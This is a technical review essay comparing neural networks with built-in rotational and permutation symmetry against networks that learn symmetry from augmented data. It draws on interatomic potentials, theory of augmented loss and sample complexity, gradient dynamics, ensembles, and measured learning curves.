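# Learning symmetries from augmented data instead of building them into the network, and when the two match at scale

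## Two ways to give a network a symmetry

A symmetry of a problem is a change to the input whose effect on the correct answer is known in advance. For example, chemists describe a single water molecule in empty space by the positions of its three atoms, nine numbers in all, and use a model to predict the molecule's energy and the force on each atom. If the whole molecule is rotated, the energy stays the same and the three force vectors rotate with it, so there is no need for a new quantum-mechanical calculation.

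An ordinary neural network does not start out with this regularity. If a water molecule has its oxygen atom at the origin and its two hydrogens at (0.96, 0, 0) and (−0.24, 0.93, 0), in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), a quarter turn about the third axis moves the hydrogens to (0, 0.96, 0) and (−0.93, −0.24, 0). For a network that multiplies each coordinate by a separate weight, the rotated molecule is effectively a different input. The network therefore has to learn the same physics again in many orientations, as Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026) point out in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*.

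A designer can choose an architecture that guarantees the symmetry for any values of the weights. Alternatively, the designer can leave the architecture unchanged and train the network on randomly rotated copies of the data until it obeys the symmetry closely enough. Researchers disagree about which works better when data and computing power are plentiful, partly because they measure different things.

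### Groups, orbits, invariance and equivariance

The rotations of three-dimensional space form a group: one rotation followed by another is a rotation, every rotation has an inverse that undoes it, and doing nothing counts as a rotation. If a group G is finite, |G| is its number of elements. The four quarter turns of a square image form a group with |G| = 4, and the two ways of labelling water's hydrogens form one with |G| = 2. There are infinitely many rotations in space, but they form a compact group, which here means that we can draw a rotation uniformly at random. Translations are not compact, since a molecule can move arbitrarily far and no uniform draw over all distances exists.

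The orbit of an input is the set of all versions of it that the group can produce. For a water molecule under rotation, the orbit is the molecule in every possible orientation.

A function f is invariant if f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every g in the group, as with the energy. It is equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x), as with the forces, where rotating the molecule and then predicting the forces gives the same result as predicting the forces and then rotating them. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) defines the force on an atom as the negative slope of the energy with respect to that atom's position. If E(Rx) = E(x) for a rotation R, differentiating both sides gives ∇E(Rx) = R∇E(x), so the forces rotate with the molecule. A model that predicts only an invariant energy and derives the forces from its slope is therefore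 automatically equivariant in its forces, while a model that outputs forces directly has no such guarantee.

### Building the symmetry in

The oldest example is the convolutional network for images. It applies the same small filter, with the same weights, at every position, so shifting the image shifts the feature map by the same amount. Each such layer is equivariant to shifts, and averaging the last feature map over all positions gives an output that is invariant to them. *Geometric Deep Learning* (Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues, 2021) treats this weight sharing as the model for a general method. One can extend it to another finite group G by applying each filter in every transformed pose and storing one feature map per pose, so computation and memory grow with |G|. In three dimensions, the choice of finite rotation groups is limited. Lippmann and Hamprecht note that, apart from groups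 built around a single axis, the only ones are the rotation groups of the Platonic solids, and the largest of these, the icosahedral group, has 60 rotations.

A simpler method is to give the network only quantities that rotation cannot change. Water has three interatomic distances, about 0.96, 0.96 and 1.52 ångströms, which determine its shape. Any network that receives only these distances gives the same energy in every orientation. The drawback appears in larger systems, where networks usually use message passing, in which each atom repeatedly collects information from its neighbours. Messages that contain only invariant numbers cannot encode direction.

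Most of the exactly equivariant models for atoms now keep directions inside the network. Each internal feature has a declared type, which can be a scalar, a vector, or a higher-order tensor that captures finer angular detail (a feature of order ℓ has 2ℓ + 1 components). Layers may only combine features in ways that respect these types. For example, a layer may add two vectors with learned weights, but it must apply the same weight to all three components of a vector. It also may not apply the usual nonlinearity to each component separately, as Lippmann and Hamprecht show with a two-dimensional example. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, leaves the vector (1, 1) unchanged. Rotating that vector by half a turn gives (−1, −1), which ReLU sends to (0, 0) instead of leaving it at (−1, −1). Designers instead compute a scalar, pass it through the nonlinearity, and use the result to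 scale the whole vector. If every layer commutes with rotation, so does the whole network, whether or not it has been trained.

### Supplying it through the data

Data augmentation changes the training loop and leaves the network as it was. For a model of energies and forces, the loop goes like this:

1. Take a training example: atomic positions, a reference energy and reference forces.
2. Draw a rotation at random, uniformly over all rotations.
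3. Rotate the positions and the reference forces by it, and leave the energy alone.
4. Run the network on the rotated positions, compare its outputs with the rotated targets, and adjust the weights.
5. When the same example comes round again, draw a fresh rotation.

In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) redraw the transformation independently in each epoch (one pass through the training set), so a network trained for a thousand epochs is trained on each example in a thousand poses. Another option is to store a fixed number of rotated copies of each example. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) shows how many copies this takes for models that are polynomials in the atomic coordinates. A carefully chosen grid of rotations makes the symmetry exact, but the number of rotations must grow at least as the cube of the polynomial's degree.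 With random rotations, the error shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of copies, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many.

Augmentation works with any architecture and any group that can be sampled, but it doesn't guarantee symmetry. The network can still represent asymmetric functions, and training pushes it away from them only on data similar to the training set. The remaining asymmetry is called the equivariance error, and it is the spread of the predictions over an orbit after each is transformed back to the original frame. This error has no guaranteed bound for a molecule unlike any in the training set.

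### Averaging at test time

There is also a way to symmetrise a network that someone has already trained. Run it on every transformed copy of the input, undo the transformation on each output, and take the mean:

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹ f(gx), with the sum over all g in G.

The result is exactly equivariant, however asymmetric f is. For a transformed input hx, the terms become g⁻¹ f(ghx). If k = gh, then g⁻¹ = hk⁻¹, and each term equals h k⁻¹ f(kx). As g runs through the whole group, so does k, so the sum is h times the old one: f̄(hx) = h f̄(x). For an infinite compact group, an integral over uniformly distributed elements replaces the sum, and *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (Zhou, Foit and colleagues, 2026) gives the same proof in that form. The paper also shows that the method doesn't extend to non-compact groups, which have no uniform distribution to average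 over, so translations and the boosts of special relativity need other methods.

Averaging over a small group takes little extra computation. In *Group Averaging for Physics Applications*, Foit, Hogg and Villar (2025) took a published network that simulates a fluid full of rod-like active particles and averaged it over the eight rotations and reflections of a square. Without retraining, the error summed over the first fifteen predicted steps fell from 10.81 to 7.01.

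The proof requires averaging over the whole group, but a network can't be run on infinitely many rotations. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) measures the symmetry error that remains after a finite average. On a synthetic task with exact rotation symmetry, an ordinary network averaged over the 60 icosahedral rotations did nearly as well in unfamiliar orientations as in familiar ones. But its symmetry residual fell no lower than about 0.012, compared with roughly 0.0000001 for an equivariant architecture, and each prediction required up to 85 times as much computation. In *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design*, Puny, Atzmon and colleagues (2021) avoid the infinite sum by averaging over a small set of poses computed from the input, such as the eight ways of aligning a point cloud with its principal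 axes. These poses rotate with the input, so the average is exact except when a shape is so regular that its principal axes are ambiguous.

Averaging can also remove the difference between the two methods. In *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), a two-layer network trained with augmentation did worse than one with invariance built in by pooling over the orbit. When the augmented network also averaged over the orbit at test time, its validation accuracy was identical to the other network's, to the last bit, at every epoch in all 245 matched runs that finished. This is because pooling over an orbit and averaging over it are the same computation. An architecture with vector and tensor features computes something different, so one should not expect exact agreement there.

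### The bitter lesson and its opponents

The case against building symmetries into a network usually starts from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton (2019). Sutton argued that the main lesson of seventy years of AI research is that general methods that make use of growing computing power beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. His examples include search in chess, search with self-play in Go, and statistical learning in speech recognition. He argued that built-in knowledge helps in the short run but later holds progress back, and that researchers should stop building in "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries".

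Sutton's essay allows more built-in structure than its reputation suggests. He grants that modern computer vision networks still use "convolution and certain kinds of invariances". His historical examples also involve human guesses about how to play or how to see, which were at best roughly right. The rotation symmetry of an isolated molecule, by contrast, is exact, so a network that enforces it rules out no correct answer. But the other half of his argument, that special-purpose machinery may make worse use of the available computation, applies to molecules as well as to chess.

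Several prominent models use augmentation instead of built-in symmetry. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules bound to them, dropped the rotation symmetry of its predecessor and was trained with augmentation. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) lists models that do the same to generate molecular shapes and new materials. For machine-learned interatomic potentials, which predict energies and forces for simulations, *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) reports that unconstrained models are more expressive and faster but have to learn the symmetry, which may require longer training.

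The geometric deep learning programme instead builds symmetry into the network. Bronstein and colleagues set out to derive network architectures from symmetries, following the mathematician Felix Klein's 1872 proposal to classify geometries by theirs. They argue that if all we know about a function is that it varies smoothly, the number of examples needed to learn it grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Symmetry helps by shrinking the set of candidate functions. Both sides accept that this helps when data are scarce, but they disagree about what happens when data are plentiful. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that symmetry still helps then, because if learning means narrowing down a set of candidates, a model that starts with a smaller set may need fewer training steps however much data there is. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh,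 2025) goes further and concludes that equivariance matters more at larger scales.

In *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?*, Chaitanya Joshi expects built-in symmetry to last in molecular simulation but fade in generative models, where transformers suit current chips better. This reminds him of the bitter lesson, but he adds that John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold, devoted his Nobel lecture to building in the right assumptions.

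### What it means to match

Much of the conflicting evidence conflicts less once one asks what each comparison held equal.

A comparison may hold the data fixed, giving both models the same set of distinct examples and letting the one trained with augmentation go over them as often as it needs. This suits fields where each example takes a lot of resources to compute or obtain by experiment, but it doesn't count the compute used by the extra passes.

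The two approaches can also be compared by FLOPs, the arithmetic operations that training takes. Researchers usually calculate these on paper, so the nominal count doesn't depend on hardware or programming. But it can mislead: Brehmer and colleagues found that two of their models with the same nominal count could differ tenfold in actual training time. Their study also shows how much the result can depend on the measure used. The augmented transformer did as well as the equivariant one when a small set of examples was reused for thousands of epochs, but with fresh data throughout, the equivariant one reached about half the loss for the same nominal FLOPs.

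GPU-hours, the time training takes on a given graphics processor, reflect what a laboratory spends more closely than FLOPs do. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh report both because equivariant networks often leave part of the chip idle. GPU-hours also depend on the quality of the software, so a faster implementation can change the ranking. Parameter count is a worse measure than either, as Joshi argues, because an equivariant layer does more arithmetic with each weight.

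People who run simulations care most about how fast the finished model runs, because they call it at every time step. Bigi and colleagues find that their unconstrained network runs very efficiently, though it often needs more epochs to train. Averaging its predictions over K rotations multiplies the computation per call by K, which offsets this advantage. Speed comparisons also tend to mix two constraints, rotational symmetry and energy conservation. Predicting forces directly, instead of computing them as the slope of an energy, makes a model two to three times faster, but that gain comes from giving up guaranteed energy conservation, not from relaxing rotational symmetry.

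Unlike these measures, *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) tests exactness, by checking whether potentials respect rotation down to numerical precision. Families with the symmetry built in, such as MACE and NequIP, score above 0.98 and mostly 1.000, while the unconstrained PET, Orb and AllScaip models score near zero. By this standard, augmentation does not match built-in symmetry at all. But a score of zero is a poor guide to accuracy, because the symmetry error can be far below the model's prediction error. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* cites two recent studies where this was the case. Whether the remaining symmetry error matters depends on what the user does with the predictions.

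Nearly every model called "unconstrained" still enforces some symmetries. The plain transformer of Brehmer and colleagues treats its input as an unordered set, so relabelling the parts cannot change its physical predictions, and they compared no model without that property. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's unconstrained network uses the positions of atoms relative to one another, which stay the same when the molecule is translated. According to Bigi and colleagues, almost all current message-passing potentials enforce permutation and translation symmetry. "Equivariant" is also a relative term. Some models that guarantee rotation symmetry, such as Meta's UMA, do not guarantee reflection symmetry, and *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* finds a clear violation of reflection symmetry. Practically all these networks give the right answer by construction when the two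 hydrogens of the water molecule are swapped or the molecule is moved without turning, and the experiments that compare augmentation with architecture nearly all test rotation.

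## What theory says augmentation can and cannot do

A problem with two inputs can show where augmentation matches built-in symmetry and where it falls short. Suppose the rule to learn is y = x₁ + x₂ and the model is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Swapping the inputs doesn't change the answer, so the symmetry group consists of the identity and the swap. Tying the weights, w₁ = w₂, builds the symmetry into the model and leaves a single number to learn. Augmentation instead leaves both weights free and adds a swapped copy of each sample to the data.

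With one training sample, (1, 0) → 1, and no augmentation, gradient descent from zero weights ends at w = (1, 0). These weights fit the sample but predict 0 for the input (0, 1), where the right answer is 1. When the swapped copy, (0, 1) → 1, is added, training ends at w = (1, 1), the same weights that training with tied weights reaches.

If the sample is instead (1, 1) → 2, its swapped copy is identical, so augmentation adds nothing. Both weights receive the same gradient at every step, so their difference never changes. From a random start (a, b), training ends where the weights sum to 2 and still differ by a − b. For example, a start at (0.6, −0.2) leads to (1.4, 0.6). The loss is zero, but the model predicts 1.4 for (1, 0) and 0.6 for (0, 1). Tied weights would have reached (1, 1) from any start.

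### The loss that augmentation minimises

Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, point out that training with augmentation is ordinary stochastic gradient descent on an averaged loss:

R_aug(f) = mean over training examples (x, y) and over g in G of ℓ(f(gx), gy),

where ℓ measures the error of a single prediction.

The same formula describes ordinary training on pairs (gx, gy), where (x, y) is an example drawn from the original data and g is drawn uniformly from the group. Applying a fixed transformation h to every pair leaves their distribution unchanged, because hg is also uniformly distributed. The augmented distribution is therefore exactly symmetric, even if the original was not. If the original was already symmetric, augmentation leaves it unchanged, as Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth (2023) note in *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant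 and Augmented Neural Networks*. In that case augmentation can help only because a training set is a finite sample, in which most orbits appear in a single pose.

For squared error, a short calculation shows why this loss favours symmetric predictors. Assume that the group acts on outputs without changing lengths, as rotations do. Then |f(gx) − gy|² = |g⁻¹f(gx) − y|², so each example compares its target y with a cloud of predictions, one for each g, all turned back to the original frame. The mean squared distance from a point to a cloud is the squared distance to the cloud's centre plus the cloud's variance. The centre is the group-averaged predictor f̄ that test-time averaging produces. Therefore

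augmented loss of f = ordinary loss of f̄ + variance of g⁻¹f(gx) over the orbit.

The last term is the equivariance error, squared and measured on the training orbits. Augmented training thus penalises asymmetry directly. Replacing f by f̄ removes the penalty and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged, so the best predictor is equivariant. For other losses the exact formula fails, but the conclusion still holds if the loss is convex in the prediction and doesn't change when prediction and target are transformed together. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, prove the matching identity for test error. When inputs and target are symmetric, the test error of f exceeds that of f̄ by exactly the squared size of f's asymmetric part.

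In the swap example it helps to write m = (w₁ + w₂)/2 for the symmetric part of the weights and v = (w₁ − w₂)/2 for the asymmetric part, with s = x₁ + x₂ and d = x₁ − x₂. The model becomes y = ms + vd, and a swap only changes the sign of d. The augmented loss of a sample is

(y − ms)² + v²d².

The first term is the loss of the model with tied weights, and the second is a penalty on v. For the sample (1, 0), d is 1 and the penalty drives v to zero. For (1, 1), d is 0 and there is no penalty.

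So the guarantee about the best predictor is incomplete, because the loss constrains the model only on the orbits of the training set. It doesn't constrain changes to the weights that leave the outputs on those orbits the same. The guarantee also assumes that the network can represent f̄. A large network usually can, at least roughly, but a small one may not be able to, and this affects how training behaves.

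### Less variance

Chen and colleagues explain the statistical benefit of augmentation as a reduction in variance. Let f be any function of the data, such as the loss or its gradient, and suppose that X and gX have the same distribution for every g. Averaging f over orbits then leaves its mean unchanged, while its variance splits in two:

variance of f = variance of the orbit average + mean variance within an orbit.

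Averaging a function over each orbit removes its variation within orbits and keeps only the variation between them. For two independent inputs of variance 1, the function f(x) = x₁ has variance 1, while its average over the swap, (x₁ + x₂)/2, has variance ½, because the other ½ was variation within orbits. Statisticians call this Rao–Blackwellisation, which improves an estimate by averaging out everything except the relevant summary of the data, here the orbit. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) applies it to estimates of the training risk.

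Chen and colleagues quantify how much augmentation improves the fitted parameters when the sample is large and the number of parameters is fixed. The more the gradient of the loss varies over an orbit, the more noise augmentation removes, and if the gradient doesn't vary, there is no gain. These theorems concern the full average over the group. Applying a single random transformation to each example gives the right gradient on average, but if the data are symmetric, that gradient is as noisy as one from an unaugmented example. The benefit builds up as training returns to the same example under different transformations.

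Chen and colleagues find that maximum-likelihood estimation with augmentation is not always as efficient as maximum-likelihood estimation restricted to symmetric parameters. Orbit averaging can leave some noise in the directions that break the symmetry, which the restricted estimate excludes. However, the restricted estimate can be harder to compute, which is one reason to augment. When the data are only approximately symmetric, augmentation also introduces bias, so it helps only if the reduction in variance outweighs that bias.

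Elesedy and Zaidi were after a sharper statement. Earlier theory had mostly given upper bounds on the error of symmetric models, and a lower upper bound doesn't prove a lower error. They studied linear regression with p inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian, a symmetric linear target and independent noise of variance σ². For an invariant target and n > p + 1 samples, fitting by least squares and then averaging the result over the group lowers the expected test error by exactly

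σ² · dim A / (n − p − 1),

where dim A is the number of independent directions in weight space that the symmetry rules out. Under the swap there is one such direction, v, so the gain is σ²/(n − 3). With all permutations of p inputs there are p − 1. The gain is never zero if there is noise and the symmetry rules anything out. It becomes infinite when the number of samples is close to the number of inputs, where ordinary least squares is itself unstable. With fewer samples than that, some gain remains even without noise.

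This theorem compares a least-squares fit with its own group average. It does not compare built-in symmetry with augmented training, although *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* cites it as if it did. In the swap problem, built-in symmetry and augmented training give the same least-squares fit whenever some sample has d ≠ 0, because the augmented loss is the tied loss plus a penalty on v. With 13 samples, the expected error above the noise level is 0.2σ² for ordinary least squares, 0.1σ² after averaging, and about 0.09σ² for both augmented and tied weights.

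### Fewer samples

By a popular rule of thumb, a symmetry group with |G| elements makes each sample worth |G| samples. The best support for this comes from kernel regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training inputs. The weights are fitted, and a fixed function called the kernel measures similarity. A kernel is invariant if transforming either input leaves the similarity unchanged. Very wide neural networks behave like kernel methods in some training regimes, so results about kernel regression may apply to them too.

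Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, show that the error of kernel regression with an invariant kernel scales as

(σ² · vol / n)^(s/(s + d/2)).

Here n is the number of samples, s the smoothness of the target counted in derivatives, d the dimension of the space of orbits, and vol the volume of that space. They also prove that no estimator can do better by more than a constant factor. A finite group G divides the volume by |G|, which has the same effect as multiplying n by |G|. On a log-log plot of error against n, this shifts the line without changing its slope.

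A continuous group also makes the error fall faster as the number of samples grows, because it lowers the dimension. Suppose the inputs fill a six-dimensional space, the three-dimensional group of rotations acts on that space, and the target has s = 6. In the best case, the space of orbits has three dimensions and the exponent rises from 2/3 to 4/5. Cutting the error by a factor of 1,000 then takes about 5,600 times as many samples instead of about 32,000. The theorem assumes a smooth target on a compact space of fixed dimension, independent noise, and a well-chosen amount of regularisation.

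Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, let the input dimension d grow with the number of samples, which is closer to how image data behaves. They draw inputs uniformly from a sphere or hypercube and study both kernels and random-feature models, which are two-layer networks with a fixed random first layer. To learn a polynomial of degree ℓ, an ordinary kernel needs many more than d^ℓ samples, whereas an invariant one needs many more than d^(ℓ−α), where α measures how much requiring invariance under the group shrinks the space of polynomials. Invariance therefore reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of d^α, though they prove this only for α up to 1.

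For cyclic shifts of an image with d pixels, α = 1 and the group has d elements, so the saving happens to equal |G|. For a 28-by-28-pixel image and a quadratic target, the threshold falls from about 615,000 samples to 784. But the rule of thumb fails in another example from Mei and colleagues, where a signal with d frequency components can shift by any distance. The group of shifts is then infinite, but the saving is still only d.

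These theorems concern kernels with the invariance built in. Mei and colleagues point out that they also cover augmentation, because for a finite group, augmenting the data and building in the invariance are equivalent in kernel regression. This is easy to show if the kernel depends only on the inner product of its inputs and the group preserves inner products. The augmented training set contains every copy of every sample, so applying a group element to all the data leaves the regression problem unchanged. Since the best fit is unique, it must be invariant, and all copies of a sample can have the same weight. Summing the kernel over the copies then gives the invariant kernel.

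Mei and colleagues find that symmetrising the output of an ordinary kernel fit after training gives no significant saving in samples. The swap example shows why. The unaugmented fit to (1, 0) → 1 was w = (1, 0), and averaging it over the swap gives (½, ½). This model is symmetric and closer to the true weights than the original fit, but it predicts ½ instead of 1 on the training sample. The augmented fit, (1, 1), is correct on every input.

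Few studies have tried to check the |G| factor on actual networks. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* made an exploratory attempt and found an exponent of 1.28, where theory predicts 1, but the interval of −0.63 to 1.72 includes zero.

### Where gradient descent goes

The results so far describe the best fit but don't establish whether training finds it. In the swap example, swapping the inputs has the same effect as swapping the weights w₁ and w₂, so the augmented loss is mirror-symmetric about the line w₁ = w₂. At any point on that line the gradient runs along the line, so gradient descent that starts on the line never leaves it.

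Nordenfors and colleagues extend this picture to deep nonlinear networks. They let the group act on every hidden layer, which induces an action on the weights. The weights that make every layer equivariant form a subspace, which takes the place of the line. They prove that when the group is compact, the loss is invariant and the nonlinearities are equivariant, the gradient of the augmented loss at any point in the subspace is the ordinary gradient with its asymmetric part removed. Augmented gradient descent that starts in the subspace therefore stays in it, and a point in the subspace is stationary for augmented training exactly when it is stationary for the equivariant network.

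Both statements require the restrictions of the original architecture to be compatible with the symmetry group. A fully connected network has no such restrictions, so it qualifies. A convolutional network qualifies for quarter turns if its filters have a square or cross-shaped outline, which a quarter turn leaves unchanged, but not if the outline is skewed. The claim that training stays in the subspace also requires an orthonormal parametrisation of the layers, because unevenly scaled coordinates change the gradient's direction.

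Nordenfors and colleagues tested these conditions on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained 90 small convolutional networks for 250 epochs under an exact quarter-turn constraint, then removed the constraint and continued training with augmentation. Networks with cross-shaped filters and orthonormal parameters stayed close to the equivariant subspace, while those with skewed filters or a stretched parametrisation drifted away.

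Networks normally start at random weights outside the subspace, so a guarantee that training stays inside it is of limited use unless the subspace also attracts them. Nordenfors and colleagues show that an equivariant solution that is strictly stable under augmented training is also strictly stable for the equivariant network, but that the converse can fail. For the equivariant network, the solution only has to be stable to perturbations within the subspace, while under augmented training it also has to be stable to those that lead out of it. In the mild case of the sample (1, 1) → 2, tied weights return to (1, 1) after any small perturbation, but free weights keep whatever value of v the perturbation gave them.

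A small change to the model makes the solution actively unstable. Let the output be the square, y = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)², and train on (1, 1) → 4 and (1, −1) → 1 with their swapped copies. The augmented loss, summed over the two samples, is

(4 − 4m²)² + (1 − 4v²)².

Tied weights have v = 0 and settle at m = 1 or m = −1, which give the same predictions. Their loss remains at 1 because they always predict 0 for the input (1, −1). With free weights, the slightest asymmetry grows until v reaches ½ or −½. One of the two resulting models has w = (1.5, 0.5) and fits all the augmented data perfectly, but it predicts 2.25 for (1, 0) and 0.25 for (0, 1). The asymmetric weights reach a lower loss because one squared unit cannot represent the symmetric function that fits the data, which is the average of the two models. A wider network with built-in symmetry could represent it.

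Nordenfors and Flinth (2025), in *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, propose to remove the instability by penalizing the asymmetric part of the weights. They prove that if the penalty is strong enough and the loss well behaved enough, augmented training converges to the equivariant subspace exponentially fast. The required strength depends on how far from the subspace training starts. In their test on MNIST, networks trained with augmentation stayed near the subspace with a penalty coefficient of 1, while those trained without augmentation drifted considerably. At 0.0001 the augmented networks drifted too. But computing the penalty requires working out the equivariant subspace, which is much of the work of designing an equivariant network.

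### Averages over many networks

A random start doesn't guarantee a symmetric network, but it makes a network and its mirror image equally likely. In the swap example with the sample (1, 1) → 2, a start at (0.6, −0.2) led to (1.4, 0.6), so a start at (−0.2, 0.6) leads to (0.6, 1.4). If every start is as likely as its swapped version, the errors cancel, and the average over all starts is (1, 1). In the squared model, half the runs end at v = ½ and half at v = −½. Averaging their predictions gives 1.25 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1).

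Gerken and Kessel, and separately Nordenfors and Flinth, turned this observation into theorems about ensembles, which are sets of networks with different random initial weights whose predictions are averaged. Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026) give a version for noisy gradient descent in *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*. If the distribution of initial weights is symmetric under the group, training on fully augmented data keeps it symmetric, and the mean prediction of an infinite ensemble is exactly equivariant throughout training. The usual Gaussian initialisation satisfies this condition whenever the group acts on the weights by rotations, reflections or permutations.

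This guarantee is stronger than the earlier ones in that it holds for every input, including inputs far from the training data. It also doesn't require convergence, so even an ensemble of untrained networks satisfies it. But it applies to an infinite ensemble. If the starting weights in the swap example are independent with standard deviation 1, averaging 100 networks still leaves a typical difference of about 0.14 between w₁ and w₂, and reducing that tenfold takes 10,000 networks. The theorem also doesn't constrain individual networks, whose weights can be as unequal as (1.4, 0.6).

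Training many networks takes many times the computation, so recent work tries to get the same cancellation from a single run. In *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Dong, Flinth and Gerken (2026) study networks that learn a probability distribution over weights and predict by averaging over draws from it. Training starts from a prior and adjusts the parameters of an approximate posterior, such as the mean and variance of each weight. They prove that if the prior and the starting distribution are symmetric under a finite group, gradient descent on augmented data keeps the learned distribution symmetric, so its average prediction is exactly equivariant.

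The family of distributions must also be closed under the group, meaning that transforming any member gives another member. The common choice of an independent Gaussian for each weight is closed when the group only permutes the weights, but not when it includes rotations that mix them, because mixing independent weights with unequal variances makes them correlated. In practice one averages a finite number of draws, and the error bound shrinks as the inverse square root of that number.

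Huang and colleagues instead average the weights, using snapshots from the end of one training run. This technique, stochastic weight averaging, produces a single network that runs as fast as any other. Near a minimum, the random choice of training examples makes the weights fluctuate. If the minimum lies in the equivariant subspace, the asymmetric part of the weights fluctuates around zero, so averaging shrinks it. Averaging T snapshots taken far enough apart reduces the expected loss due to asymmetry by a factor of about T.

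Averaging snapshots also reduces the rest of the excess loss. Huang and colleagues prove that, for finite groups and in the limit of infinitely wide networks that classify their training data well, averaging improves symmetry more than overall accuracy. They also observe the improvement in experiments on images and molecular graphs.

But their analysis assumes that training is already near a strict, equivariant minimum. Weight averaging can't help with the sample (1, 1) → 2, where v stays at 0.4 throughout the run and every snapshot has the same error. It also doesn't help the squared model once a run has settled at v = ½. An ensemble works in both cases because its members start from different weights.

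### One network, trained by Adam, for a finite time

Practitioners usually train one finite-width network from random weights with Adam and stop after a fixed amount of computation. None of these theorems guarantees that such a network will be close to equivariant. The kernel results describe exact solutions of a simpler problem. The subspace results apply to a single finite network, but they assume gradient descent with full augmentation. Without the extra penalty, they also assume that training starts inside the subspace or close to a stable point in it.

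Adam itself breaks one of the assumptions, because it divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. This does no harm if the group only permutes weights, because two weights that start equal and receive equal gradients take equal steps. But rotations of vector features mix weights, and rescaling each weight's step separately doesn't commute with that mixing. The effect resembles that of the stretched parametrisation in the MNIST experiment, where networks drifted out of the equivariant subspace, except that Adam's stretching changes during training.

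Even plain gradient descent can leave the model asymmetric if training stops too soon. Suppose the training sample is (1, 0.9) → 1.9, which is almost its own mirror image. Now d is 0.1, so the augmented loss does penalise v, and training will eventually reach (1, 1). But the error in m shrinks at a rate proportional to s² = 3.61, while v shrinks at a rate proportional to d² = 0.01, which is 361 times slower. By the time the error in m has fallen to 1 per cent of its initial value, v has fallen by only a little more than 1 per cent. The remaining asymmetry is hard to detect from the training loss. With v = 0.4, the model still predicts 1.4 for (1, 0) and 0.6 for (0, 1), but the asymmetry adds only 0.0016 to the loss.

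## How quickly an ordinary network learns a rotation symmetry

The training loss is a poor guide to a network's symmetry, so researchers measure the equivariance error directly. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) did this for 410 pretrained image classifiers in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*. They measured how fast the output, with the transformation undone, begins to change as the image starts to shift, rotate or shear. Among equally accurate classifiers, convolutional networks were no more equivariant to shifts than transformers, even though convolution was chosen for its shift symmetry. Larger models, more data and better training recipes could reduce the error by more than a smoothing filter added to one network for that purpose. Gruver and colleagues attribute the error to aliasing, in which ordinary nonlinearities create detail too fine for the pixel grid,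 and this detail then appears as coarser patterns that move incorrectly when the image moves.

The classifiers were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less so on medical images, which resemble neither. The survey covered only trained models and very small transformations. It shows that networks can learn much of a symmetry through training, but not how long that takes.

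### Splitting the loss

In *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025) tracked the symmetry error of three molecular networks as a share of the loss, starting from the first steps of training. This share is exact for squared error because the held-out loss, like the augmented loss, splits into the error of the orbit-averaged prediction and the squared equivariance error.

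Suppose the target is 1.3 and the back-rotated outputs are 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.0. Their mean is 1.05, which misses the target by 0.25 and contributes 0.0625 to the loss. The outputs differ from their mean by 0.05, −0.15, 0.15 and −0.05, and the mean square of these differences, 0.0125, is the symmetry error. The two contributions add up to 0.075, which equals the mean of the four squared errors. Test-time averaging would remove the symmetry error, which is 17% of the loss.

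This assumes that the four copies are the whole orbit. If they are a random sample from infinitely many rotations, the spread around the sample's own mean underestimates the true spread. Shen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the measured spread by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of copies. In the example, this raises the share to 22%. They used ten rotations per input for two of their networks and four for the third. In a check on a network with a 4% share, ten rotations gave a standard error of about 0.15 percentage points.

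### Three learning curves

EScAIP is a graph transformer that predicts the forces on a molecule's atoms. Shen and colleagues trained a version with 6 million parameters on 950,000 structures from SPICE, a dataset of quantum-mechanical calculations on small molecules. Symmetry error fell to about 0.1% of the validation loss within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. It was lowest a quarter of the way through the first epoch, after roughly 3,700 batches of 64 structures. When they trained on only 500 structures, one per step, it was lowest in the fourth epoch, before step 2,000. So the timing depended much more on the number of weight updates than on the number of distinct molecules. Changing the optimiser or learning rate made the most difference, and changing the model's size between 1 and 6 million parameters made the least.

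Proteína generates protein backbones by flow matching, learning a velocity field that carries random noise (flow time 0) to a protein structure (flow time 1). The researchers trained versions with 60 and 400 million parameters on 225,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, with random rotations as augmentation. Again the share dropped within 1,000 to 10,000 steps at every flow time. On the full dataset, the drop came 4% of the way through the first epoch. With about 200 structures, it took the same number of steps, or 53 epochs. After a million steps, the share was 0.04% at flow time 0, but about 6% at flow time 0.9 and 3% at 0.99.

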